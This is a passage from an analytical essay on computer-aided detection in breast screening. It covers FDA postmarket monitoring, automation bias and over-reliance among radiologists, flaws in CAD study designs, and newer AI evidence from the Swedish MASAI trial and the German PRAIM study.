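Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that FDA guidance already allowed the agency to authorise some devices while questions about their effectiveness remained open, and to answer those questions with postmarket data. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers, a question the paper does not address.

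The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports postmarket controls proportionate to risk but objects to sharp category boundaries, because a small difference in how a company describes its product could bring a much heavier burden. It also doesn't want the FDA to assume that a device is riskier just because patients use it themselves.

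In 2025, the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and received more than 100 comments, which MedTech Dive summarises. AdvaMed, a trade group for device companies, said that existing quality rules were enough and that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, might need no special monitoring.

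CAD is a counterexample to the second argument, because a locked model can do better or worse as the people and machines around it change. CAD software didn't learn from the clinics that used it, but the clinics replaced their film equipment with digital machines, and radiologists gained experience or perhaps became complacent.

The American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, ranging from periodic checks to continuous surveillance depending on risk. It said that many hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff. The concern about money and expertise is fair, but manufacturers don't usually know what happened to the patients, and with CAD, hospitals often didn't either.

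Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wanted the FDA to count burdens that incident reports leave out, including "extra visits, extra tests" and mental distress. Those are the main harms of a false alarm in breast screening. Of all these proposals, hers is the most relevant to CAD, although the number of extra tests would still have to be compared with the number in care without the device.

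### ECRI's hospital network

ECRI, whose analysts produced one of the 2008 reviews of CAD, is now trying to build some of the missing infrastructure. In August 2026 it extended its existing network for reporting device problems to cover AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). In November, Schabacker told a conference in Las Vegas that ECRI had a contract from the FDA to develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. He was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable or contract value (Health Data Management, 2026, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*). ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

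According to 康, participating hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data. ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory and publish the results on a public dashboard, so that regulators, manufacturers and hospitals can spot problems early.

Pooling data this way should help detect faults that are too rare for one hospital to notice. It could also show that a device works well in large city hospitals but badly in small rural ones. Whether it can show that a device helps patients depends on which hospitals join. If they all use the device, ECRI can compare them with each other and with their own earlier months of use, but a device that has no effect at any hospital will look reliable because its results are consistent.

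Schabacker also questioned how much protection a human reviewer provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray the software has read, but it won't know how many serious errors the clinician catches unless it checks. He urged hospitals to decide, before installing a system, who has the authority to intervene when something goes wrong.

### Would monitoring have caught CAD?

The FDA asked for a study of CAD after approval. R2 submitted a protocol for the ImageChecker in December 1998, and the agency approved it on 10 February 1999, according to Beudamed. The entry for that decision does not include the study's question, size or deadline.

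The company's required study, whatever its purpose, didn't settle whether CAD worked in ordinary clinics. Nine years later, Hologic's manual still relied on the tests on old films, and Fenton's 2007 study came from university researchers, not the company. If the FDA approved CAD expecting later evidence to resolve some uncertainty, the required study did not visibly do so.

Incident reports could not have filled the gap. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, radiologists without CAD miss 12 of 60 cancers. If CAD makes them slightly careless and they miss 13, nothing distinguishes the extra miss from the other 12. And if the software fails to mark a cancer, that isn't a malfunction, because its makers never promised that it would mark them all.

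Even perfect reporting would not have shown the FDA whether CAD reduced the number of missed cancers. At the same rates, the roughly 26 million screening examinations that American radiologists read with CAD each year would include about 156,000 women with cancer, and radiologists would miss about 31,000 of them. If clinics had reported every miss, the FDA still could not have told from those reports whether the number would have been 25,000 or 37,000 without CAD.

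Nobody reports a benefit that never occurred. If CAD fails to draw a radiologist's attention to a cancer, the woman's experience is the same as it would have been without the software, so neither she nor her doctor can tell that it should have helped her.

Drift detection has a similar problem, because it compares a system with its own past. CAD seems to have added little from the beginning, so a monitor that used CAD's first months as the baseline would have found nothing wrong.

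A clinic that compared its results with those from before it bought CAD would have done better, at least for some outcomes. The table shows how many examinations such a clinic would need for an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level. It assumes that the clinic screens 10,000 women a year, 60 of them with cancer, that it knows its earlier rate exactly, and that nothing else has changed.

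| Change after installing CAD | Examinations needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate rises from 10.1% to 13.2% | About 800 | One month |
| Cancers found rise by 20%, from 4.1 to 4.9 per 1,000 | About 50,000 | Five years |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 75% | About 88,000 | Nine years |

The seven clinics in Fenton's 2007 study could have noticed very quickly that recalls had risen by the amount in the first row. But they would probably have accepted the extra recalls in exchange for finding more cancers, as the FDA had done with the MammoReader. They would have needed about five years to discover that they weren't finding more cancers, and by then they would have had new software.

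Mammography was also better monitored than most of medicine. American law requires mammography clinics to follow up the women they recall and to compare biopsy results with the radiologist's reading. Clinics don't have to trace the women they send home with a clear result, including any whose cancers they missed. Radiologists therefore learn much more from the required audits about their false alarms than about their misses.

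Researchers found the problem only when they linked the readings to cancer registries, which record a diagnosis wherever a woman receives it, and compared examinations with and without CAD. A supporter of monitoring can reasonably count this as a success, because the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium was already collecting data continuously, for many purposes, when CAD arrived. It also included clinics that didn't use CAD, which ordinary product monitoring leaves out.

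That comparison gets harder as a product spreads. By 2016, 92% of digital facilities had CAD, and the few without it were probably unusual in other ways. If regulators want to release a product early and learn from its use, they need to start collecting outcome data while many clinics still work without it.

Regulators also need to act on what they learn. The FDA can withdraw its approval if new evidence shows that a device is unsafe or ineffective. It left CAD on the market after the 2007 study and Lehman's 2015 study, and in 2020 it moved these products to a lower risk class with a lighter review.

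## Why CAD's test results did not carry over to practice

CAD was either a weak product or a decent one whose tests overstated its benefit. Newer, stronger software that passes the same kind of test could deliver the benefit its results suggest if CAD was simply weak, but it could still disappoint if the tests were misleading.

The software marked cancers reasonably well. When Freer and Ulissey tried it on 12,860 women at their Texas centre, it marked 40 of the 49 cancers they found, and the radiologist alone found 41, according to Nover and colleagues. In the British randomised trial, one reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers without it. So most of the plausible explanations concern what radiologists did with the marks, or how researchers measured the gain.

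### Thousands of wrong marks for each useful one

Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD places 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer it helps find. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year sees about 12 women with cancer and overlooks two or three of them. At three marks per examination, she also sees about 6,000 marks. If the software marks three-quarters of the cancers she overlooks, about two of those marks can help her. This experience teaches her that she could dismiss every mark on a spot she had already passed over and be right 99.97% of the time.

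Experience also encourages radiologists to dismiss CAD's marks. They see false marks on nearly every examination, but if they dismiss a correct one, they may not find out for a year, if ever.

In Freer and Ulissey's study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks. Radiologists have to reject most marks, because a clinic that acted on every mark would recall almost all its patients. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003) reports an Italian test in which the software marked the mammograms of 73 out of 89 healthy women. CAD's benefit therefore depends on whether radiologists reject the right marks.

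Radiologists often ignore CAD's correct marks. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) gave eight radiologists 300 old examinations, including 66 with cancers missed in the clinic. CAD had the most to offer in these 66 cases, but on average the radiologists ignored 71% of its correct marks.

Burhenne's study of old films had concluded that CAD could cut radiologists' misses by 77%, assuming they acted on every correct mark. If they act on only 29%, the reduction is about 22%. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and radiologists miss 12 of them, CAD would then help find fewer than three more, raising detection by about 6%. The community studies could have missed a gain that small. The calculation is rough because it combines two different sets of films, but it suggests that ignored marks alone could account for much of the shortfall.

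It is less clear that false marks lead radiologists to ignore correct ones. In the British trial, Fiona Gilbert's team examined 201 cancers for which they knew what the software had marked. Readers using CAD recalled 160 of these women and missed 41 cancers, 16 of which the software had correctly marked, AuntMinnie reports. Readers were no more likely to ignore a correct mark on images with many marks than on images with few. But 16 cases are too few to settle the question, and a radiologist in the habit of dismissing marks might do so on every image, however many marks it has.

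### Treating an unmarked area as safe

Radiologists can also trust the software too much. Stephen Taplin, then at the Group Health Cooperative in Seattle, led an experiment in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, with CAD in one session and without it in another six months apart. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives the results for cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram:

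| | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Cancers that CAD marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Cancers that CAD left unmarked | 37.4% | 30.1% |

The software's correct marks barely helped radiologists. Among visible cancers that the software left unmarked, radiologists found about seven fewer in every hundred than they had found without it. The same radiologists read the same films both times, so the difficulty of seeing unmarked cancers can't explain the drop. Taplin said the study showed "that it is hard to ignore the technology", and thought the radiologists might have been deferring to the software over their own judgement.

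The instructions for CAD forbid this, but Ciatto and colleagues saw signs of the same behaviour. In their study, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms without CAD, then again one or two weeks later with printouts of its marks. The software had left 16 of the 31 cancers unmarked, so each round included 304 readings of an unmarked cancer. Radiologists reported a suspicion in 77 of these readings without CAD and in 31 with the printouts.

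The headline result of the Italian study omits this loss. Ciatto and colleagues reported that CAD raised sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1%, or from 190 to 248 correct readings out of 589. They assumed that CAD could only add recalls, so they counted a cancer as found if the radiologist had reported it in the first session, even if the same radiologist did not report it in the second. The second session added 58 correct readings of marked cancers but lost 46 of unmarked ones. If the second set of decisions had stood, sensitivity would have been at most 34.3%, a gain of about two percentage points instead of ten.

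Ciatto and colleagues stated the assumption openly and defended it as consistent with the intended use of CAD. The assumption also made CAD look worse in one respect, because any false alarms that radiologists dropped in the second session still counted against it. But the study therefore measured how CAD would perform if radiologists followed the instructions perfectly, and data in the same paper suggest that they didn't.

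In Freer and Ulissey's study, the software led to eight cancers that the radiologist had missed, but it failed to mark nine that the radiologist had found. If radiologists always took the absence of a mark as an all-clear, they would miss more cancers than the software helped them find. This danger may be greatest when a radiologist is already unsure. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, reported that CAD marked 65% of masses on only one of the two views of the breast, according to Diagnostic Imaging. A radiologist who is undecided about a mass on one view and sees no mark there may decide against further tests.

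### Recalling more women or reading better

A rise in sensitivity doesn't show that CAD made anyone better at recognising cancer. Suppose a radiologist gives each woman a suspicion score. Healthy women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of women with cancer follow one with a mean of 2.12 and the same standard deviation. If the radiologist recalls every woman who scores above 1.28, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%. The table shows how the results for 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, change when the threshold moves and when the radiologist gets better at telling the two groups apart.

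| | Recall above | Average score with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.28 | 2.12 | 80% | 90% | 48 | 994 |
| Lower threshold | 1.13 | 2.12 | 84% | 87% | 50 | 1,292 |
| Higher threshold | 1.48 | 2.12 | 74% | 93% | 44 | 696 |
| Better discrimination | 1.28 | 2.28 | 84% | 90% | 50 | 994 |

Lowering the threshold and improving discrimination each find two more cancers, but lowering the threshold also means recalling about 300 more healthy women. The first three rows are points on one ROC curve, and the last is a point on a higher one.

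The results of Fenton's first study look very much like the effect of a change in threshold. On the assumptions above, a threshold change that lowered specificity from 90.2% to 87.2%, as happened at his seven clinics, should have raised sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.5%. Measured sensitivity was 84.0%. The clinics saw few cancers, so the close match is partly luck, but the result leaves little of the rise in sensitivity to be explained by better discrimination.

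Nishikawa and colleagues found something similar in their experiment. With CAD, sensitivity rose by 9.9% and recalls by 12.1%. Their summary measure of accuracy, which accounts for false alarms and whether the radiologist located the cancer, rose only from 0.641 to 0.659, and the confidence interval for the change just included zero. CAD may have helped these radiologists tell slightly better which patients had cancer, but most of the rise in sensitivity probably came from their being more willing to recall patients.

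In the Italian study, CAD's benefit depended on how visible the cancer was on the old film. For cancers that a panel had judged clearly visible, sensitivity rose by 12.4 percentage points with CAD, while recalls of healthy women rose by 7.0 points. For cancers that showed only minimal signs, sensitivity rose by 8.4 points to 30.7%, but radiologists were recalling 23.9% of healthy women. Ciatto and colleagues remarked that recalling 20% to 25% of the cases at random would have caught almost as many of these subtle cancers.

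CAD doesn't always make radiologists more likely to recall women. In Taplin's experiment, radiologists became slightly better at clearing healthy women when they used it, perhaps because they took unmarked areas as reassurance. A mark may lower their threshold for recall in one part of the image, while the absence of a mark raises it elsewhere. This would improve accuracy if the marks added information that radiologists didn't already have, and if radiologists gave them the right weight. Lehman's data show no sign that CAD made ordinary radiologists more accurate. The area under the ROC curve (over the range of false-positive rates that occurred in practice) was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without it.

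### Reading in a test and reading in a clinic

Cancer is common in test sets but rare in clinics, which could change how radiologists read scans. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they gave 100 old cases false names and slipped them into the daily work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. Half of the cases had cancer, but adding them raised the share of women with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and nobody reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours.

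The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the test session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms were somewhat more common in the test (27% versus 20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

The rarity of cancer may not be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in the test also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue, however, that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that the pattern matches laboratory experiments in which people search for rare objects. The images also had CAD marks, which evidently did not prevent the misses.

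A test could understate or overstate CAD's value. Alert readers miss fewer cancers and leave the software less to add, so a test might understate its value, as Ciatto and colleagues argued about their own study. But each mark is also far more likely to be right in a test, where cancers are more common. Suppose the software places three false marks on each examination and marks 80% of cancers. If half the cases are cancers, about one mark in nine is right. In a clinic, with six cancers per 1,000 women, about one in 600 is right. Radiologists therefore have good reason to take each mark seriously in a test, but little reason to do so in the clinic.

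Telling readers that cancer is rare might not be enough to correct for this. In the experiment by Branch and colleagues with an imaginary CAD system, radiologists' estimates of the chance of cancer did not differ significantly between trials in which 0.5% of the women had cancer and trials in which 5% did. The cases radiologists have seen recently may affect them more than a cancer rate shown on a screen.

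The area under the ROC curve seems to change less with the rate of disease. Evans and colleagues report that David Gur, a radiology researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues varied this rate in a laboratory study and found no change in the area. A later analysis of the same data found that the readers' confidence had changed, which suggests that their threshold had moved. This supports the FDA's preference for summaries of the ROC curve over sensitivity and specificity alone. But none of these experiments compared reading with and without CAD at different rates of disease, so we don't know whether a gain from CAD is as stable.

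In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur's team also compared nine experienced radiologists' decisions in the clinic with their decisions on the same mammograms in a laboratory. The radiologists did significantly better in the clinic, which seems to contradict the results of Evans and colleagues. They also differed less from one another in the clinic.

*Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013) offers a partial explanation. In earlier studies where readers did better in the clinic than in the test, they had sometimes had help in the clinic that the test withheld, such as CAD or additional images. In the 2013 study, ten Australian readers reread 200 of their own past cases, with more nearly equal information in the two settings. Agreement between clinic and test was about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.77 for readers who took the same test twice. Sensitivity seemed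 higher in the test, but half the cancers in a full set were ones the reader had missed the first time, so clinical sensitivity was about 50% by design and was likely to rise on any rereading.

A test can therefore describe a group of readers fairly and still get their error rates wrong, in a direction that is hard to predict. Nishikawa's radiologists seem to have been unusually ready to recall women. Diagnostic Imaging reports that, in what appears to be the same experiment, radiologists recalled 76 of the 234 healthy women when reading without CAD and 85 when reading with it. The recall rate without CAD was 32%, about three times the rate in American clinics.

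Ciatto and colleagues relied on the argument that a comparison of reading with and without CAD is still fair if the test distorts both equally. This argument fails if the test also changes how much readers trust CAD's marks, which may well happen when one mark in nine is right.

### Looking twice

Freer and Ulissey avoided the problem of artificial cases by studying ordinary patients. In their sequential study, the radiologist decided once before seeing CAD's marks and again afterwards. The number of cancers detected rose from 41 to 49, or 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, so about 154 more women were recalled, or about 19 for each additional cancer. The share of cancers at an early stage (0 or I) rose from 73% to 78%, so all eight additional cancers must have been at an early stage.

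Levman trusts this kind of study because it compares readings of the same mammogram with and without CAD, so differences between the women don't affect the result. But a careless first reading, done without CAD, can still inflate the gain. Suppose careful radiologists would have found 45 of the 49 cancers without CAD. The gain would then be 9%, less than half the published figure, and the difference would come from carelessly missing cancer in four of nearly 13,000 women.

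A sequential study also can't show CAD reducing cancer detection if radiologists follow the instructions, which let CAD add recalls but never remove them. Freer and Ulissey's study could therefore measure only the size of any gain. Losses like those in Taplin's experiment, where radiologists did not recall patients whose cancers CAD had not marked, would not appear in the results.

A crossover design, which has separate reading sessions with and without the software, avoids both problems. *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* describes the crossover design as the one researchers consider most valid, and the sequential design as quicker and cheaper but possibly biased. But a clinic can hardly run a crossover on its own patients, because it would have to read every mammogram twice.

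Other sequential studies found smaller gains. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), a study of 21,349 mammograms, CAD raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 113, or 7.6%. Freer and Ulissey's 19.5% gain also came from eight additional cancers, but in a smaller group. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for their gain runs from about 8% to 38%, so chance probably inflated their result.

In 2004, Gur's group published a comparison of 24 radiologists' results before and after their academic practice introduced CAD. The radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 women in 56,432 examinations without CAD and 3.55 in 59,139 with it, a rise of 1.7%. The recall rate stayed at 11.4%. The seven busiest radiologists did no better with CAD, which counts against the idea that it mainly benefits people with a lot of practice. Gur told HealthDay, "We are not saying that CAD is not good, just that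 in our environment ..."

A true gain in detection of around 10% would fit both studies, because the confidence interval for Gur's result runs from a fall of 11% to a rise of 19%. Before-and-after comparisons like Gur's also have the weakness that Nishikawa described, which is that detection rises for only a year if CAD merely brings diagnoses forward.

The larger studies of CAD show the same split. In those Nishikawa reviewed, before-and-after comparisons found on average less than 2% more cancers with CAD, while sequential studies found 9.3% more, according to *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies*.

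Careless first readings and Nishikawa's model would each explain this. Both also predict that radiologists' first readings will find fewer cancers once a clinic has CAD. In Nishikawa's example, the number falls from 100 to 90 because radiologists already found some of the cancers the year before with the help of CAD's marks. Detection rates therefore can't separate the two explanations, which is another reason to look at the stage of the cancers and at interval cancers.

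### Better software, better tests and studies in use

Better software should help most by reducing false marks. Suppose it placed one false mark per ten examinations instead of three per examination. Of the marks on spots that the radiologist had passed over, about one in 110 would be on a cancer, up from one in 3,300. That rate is still low, but she would see far fewer marks and could look at each one properly.

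How CAD displays its findings can also affect how well radiologists use it. Hupse's team tested software that hid its findings until the reader clicked on a suspicious area, then showed how suspicious the area was. Readers did better with this than with marks that appeared automatically, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. A hospital could therefore get more from the same algorithm by changing when and how radiologists see its output.

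Over-reliance is harder to fix with better software. Software that misses fewer cancers gives radiologists fewer chances to be misled, but they may trust it more and check less when it does miss one. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a recent test of a newer AI system in which unaided radiologists had 32% higher sensitivity than radiologists using the AI on cancers it had missed. The researchers had deliberately filled the set of 60 mammograms with the AI's mistakes, so the result doesn't show whether the system helps overall. *Automation bias in action* (2026) recommends taking over-reliance into account when setting the software's threshold, but a setting that misses fewer cancers will also bring back some of the false marks.

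Better premarket tests would have given the FDA a more accurate picture of CAD. Taplin's experiment used old films, a high proportion of cancer cases and readers who knew they were being tested, yet it found no gain in sensitivity, a year before Fenton's first study of clinics. Lehman and colleagues cite another large reader study, on digital mammograms, in which CAD had no effect on radiologists' interpretations. The early premarket tests misled mainly because they measured the software's marks and assumed how radiologists would respond. A crossover test that counted radiologists' actual decisions, including the cancers they dismissed, would have exposed much of the problem.

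However, Nishikawa's reader study did find higher sensitivity, so a regulator who saw only one such test could have concluded either that CAD helped or that it didn't, depending on the test. A test session is also too short to show how a radiologist's trust in the software develops over months. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (2005), a British assessment that found no case for CAD in the national screening programme, noted that readers might have used the marks better once accustomed to them, and that marks might have effects in routine use that an experiment can't detect. Those effects could also be harmful, if radiologists learn to ignore the marks or rely on them too much. Only a study of radiologists using the software in their ordinary work can show whether the effects are good or bad.

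Clinics could run such a study by adding known cases to their routine work, which Evans and colleagues suggested as a way to check how well radiologists read. A clinic could also hide the software's marks on a random half of those cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of cancers missed from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 590 readings of known cancers, half of them with marks, rather than hundreds of thousands of women. The hospital in Evans's study completed 50 in nine months, so a dozen similar hospitals could finish in about the same time. This would show whether radiologists find more cancers with the software in daily practice, but not whether the women live longer.

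## Whether newer medical AI repeats the CAD record

The engineers who built CAD chose which image features it should look for. Most newer products use deep learning, in which the software learns from many thousands of labelled images what a cancer, a polyp or a blood clot looks like. Their makers can fairly argue that CAD's record belongs to an older technology, but clinicians still have to decide what to do with the output, and the FDA still clears most of these products without asking whether patients fare better with them.

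### How many cleared devices have a trial behind them

Lunde searched for trials of each of 1,357 authorised AI devices listed in the FDA's database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. The search covered ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry of trials, and PubMed, an index of medical papers. Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a registered prospective trial, which recruits patients first and then records what happens to them. Twelve had posted results, and just three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

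Radiology did worst among the major specialties. Three of its 1,059 devices had a registered trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Nearly three-quarters of the trials in the review had fewer than 500 patients.

This method could miss trials listed in another registry, which the British team behind a very large mammography trial used. It could also miss trials whose records may describe "an AI system" without naming the product. The FDA lists each authorisation separately, so a product with several versions can count several times while its one trial counts once. Companies also give the FDA data that nobody else sees. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the review's co-authors, told AuntMinnie that they had expected thin evidence but "did not expect three". His team added that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep".

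*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of the FDA's radiology clearances, which found prospective testing for 5% of devices and randomised trials for fewer than 2%. The methods differ, and 5% is more than ten times the 0.3% of radiology devices with a registered trial, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact number. On either count, though, the great majority of devices have no such test.

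A trial that counted deaths would be out of proportion for some of the 1,357 devices, such as those that reduce noise in a scan or measure the size of a heart chamber. The products that claim to help clinicians find disease most resemble CAD, and a few of them now have far better evidence than CAD ever had.

### The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

The strongest counterexample to CAD is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. Between April 2021 and December 2022, her team randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-western Sweden to either standard screening with two readers or AI-supported screening. The AI was Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The FDA has cleared it too, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

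Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading. The riskiest 1% of examinations carried an extra flag, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

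The researchers let radiologists see the risk score from the start, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely and look harder when they knew it was fairly likely. CAD, by contrast, marked nearly every examination, so radiologists could learn very little about a woman's risk from the presence of a mark.

The table combines these results with the later follow-up by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

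| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Of these, in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
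| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) while doing 44% fewer readings. They made 83 more recalls and found 76 more cancers, or about one additional recall for each additional cancer. In Freer and Ulissey's study, one of the most favourable to CAD, there were about 19 additional recalls for each additional cancer.

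The comparison was also demanding. Mammograms in the AI group were read 1.15 times on average, so the trial mostly compared one radiologist using software with two working without it. The older British trial of CAD made the same comparison and found that the two approaches performed about equally.

Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. Of the 21 additional cases of DCIS in the AI group, 12 were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive, nine were intermediate-grade, and none were low-grade. This partly addresses the concern that software mainly finds harmless disease, although some of the intermediate-grade cases may never have caused harm.

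Radiologists also kept using their own judgment, recalling only 38.9% of the women with the extra-high-risk flag despite the instruction to recall them. That is still a much larger share than with CAD, where radiologists had rejected nearly all of the marks. Because the trial introduced the risk scores, the hidden marks and the instruction to recall together, their separate effects can't be determined.

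The gain grew during the trial. It was about 20% among the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. For the overall gain to reach 29%, it must have been more than 50% among the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the software and coming to trust it. The increase could also be due to chance, because there were only about 150 cancers in that last group.

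#### The interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers. Because AI would halve the human reading, the researchers wanted to show that it did not let more cancers through. They decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The procedure passed because the upper limit, an 18% increase, was just below the 20% margin.

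The same interval shows that the trial did not establish a reduction. A difference of 11 women in more than 100,000 could easily be chance (p = 0.41). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), publicity that came from *The Lancet*, nevertheless presented the 12% difference as an effect of AI. The difference in aggressive subtypes was larger, with 43 cases with AI and 59 without, but a rough confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 1.1.

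Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer in the following two years. Over the whole period, the AI group had 420 cancers and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, so apart from chance, the 65 additional cancers are ones that doctors would otherwise have found at a later screen or never found. Nishikawa's model of CAD also applies here, because it predicts a rise in detection in the first round that fades afterwards, and MASAI measured only one round. The number of cancers found at these women's next screen would help to distinguish earlier diagnosis from unnecessary diagnosis.

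In this programme, one radiologist with Transpara probably did at least as well as two without it. CAD never had both a trial result that good and good results in routine use afterwards.

### Routine screening in Germany and Denmark

The German study PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, comes closest to the community studies of CAD. It covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Germany uses two readers, and both continued to read every mammogram.

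The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, worked differently from Transpara. It labelled some examinations as normal, and its "safety net" warned radiologists when they had just cleared a mammogram that the software rated as highly suspicious. Radiologists therefore made the first reading unaided and were interrupted only if there was a serious disagreement. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

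Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, so they could have used it more often on easier or harder cases. The researchers adjusted for this, but could only account for recorded differences. Several of the researchers also worked for Vara. The study's size doesn't reduce either problem.

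*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites similar evidence from a non-randomised before-and-after comparison in Denmark, in which detection rose by 17%, readings fell by 34% and false positives fell by 32%. Hernström and colleagues describe smaller gains in two studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, in which adding AI to the reading process raised detection by only 4% to 5%. They suggest that differences in the software, or in how it was fitted into the work, might explain why these results differed from their own.

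European programmes are adopting AI without waiting for more data. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to use it. Lång calls this "a rather low bar to get started", since a clinic mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. A shortage of radiologists is also pushing regions to adopt it. The case for adopting AI now is much stronger than the case for CAD was in 2001, but as with CAD, wide adoption will make it harder to find clinics without the software to compare with.

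### Why the result may not carry over to the United States

In an interview with Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the breast radiologist Wendie Berg called MASAI an excellent use case for AI, which can replace the second human reader in Europe. Most American clinics have no second reader to replace, so they can't cut 44% of their readings this way. They need to know whether one radiologist does better with the software than without it.

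If one reader with AI does better than two readers without it, then AI should also help a reader working alone, and this is probably true for the Swedish radiologists. But the same reasoning applied to the British trial suggested that CAD would help a lone reader, and American clinics saw little sign that it did.

Recall rates also differed. Swedish radiologists recalled 1.9% of women without AI, while those in Lehman's American data recalled about 9%. A radiologist who recalls that many women is already investigating some of the faint findings that AI points out to a Swedish radiologist, so AI may find fewer additional cancers.

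An American study gives an idea of the false alarms involved. Milch's team ran AI on past screening examinations and compared its ratings with what the radiologists had decided, Imaging Technology News (2025) reports. On ordinary digital mammograms:

| | Sensitivity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 7.2% |
| AI, counting only "elevated risk" | 74.4% | 14.0% |
| AI, also counting "intermediate risk" | 94.0% | 41.8% |

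If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, about one in 31 of those with an elevated rating would have it. That is a far more useful warning than a CAD mark. But nobody proposes to recall every woman the software flags, so the radiologist would still have to dismiss about 30 flagged women without cancer for each one who has it.

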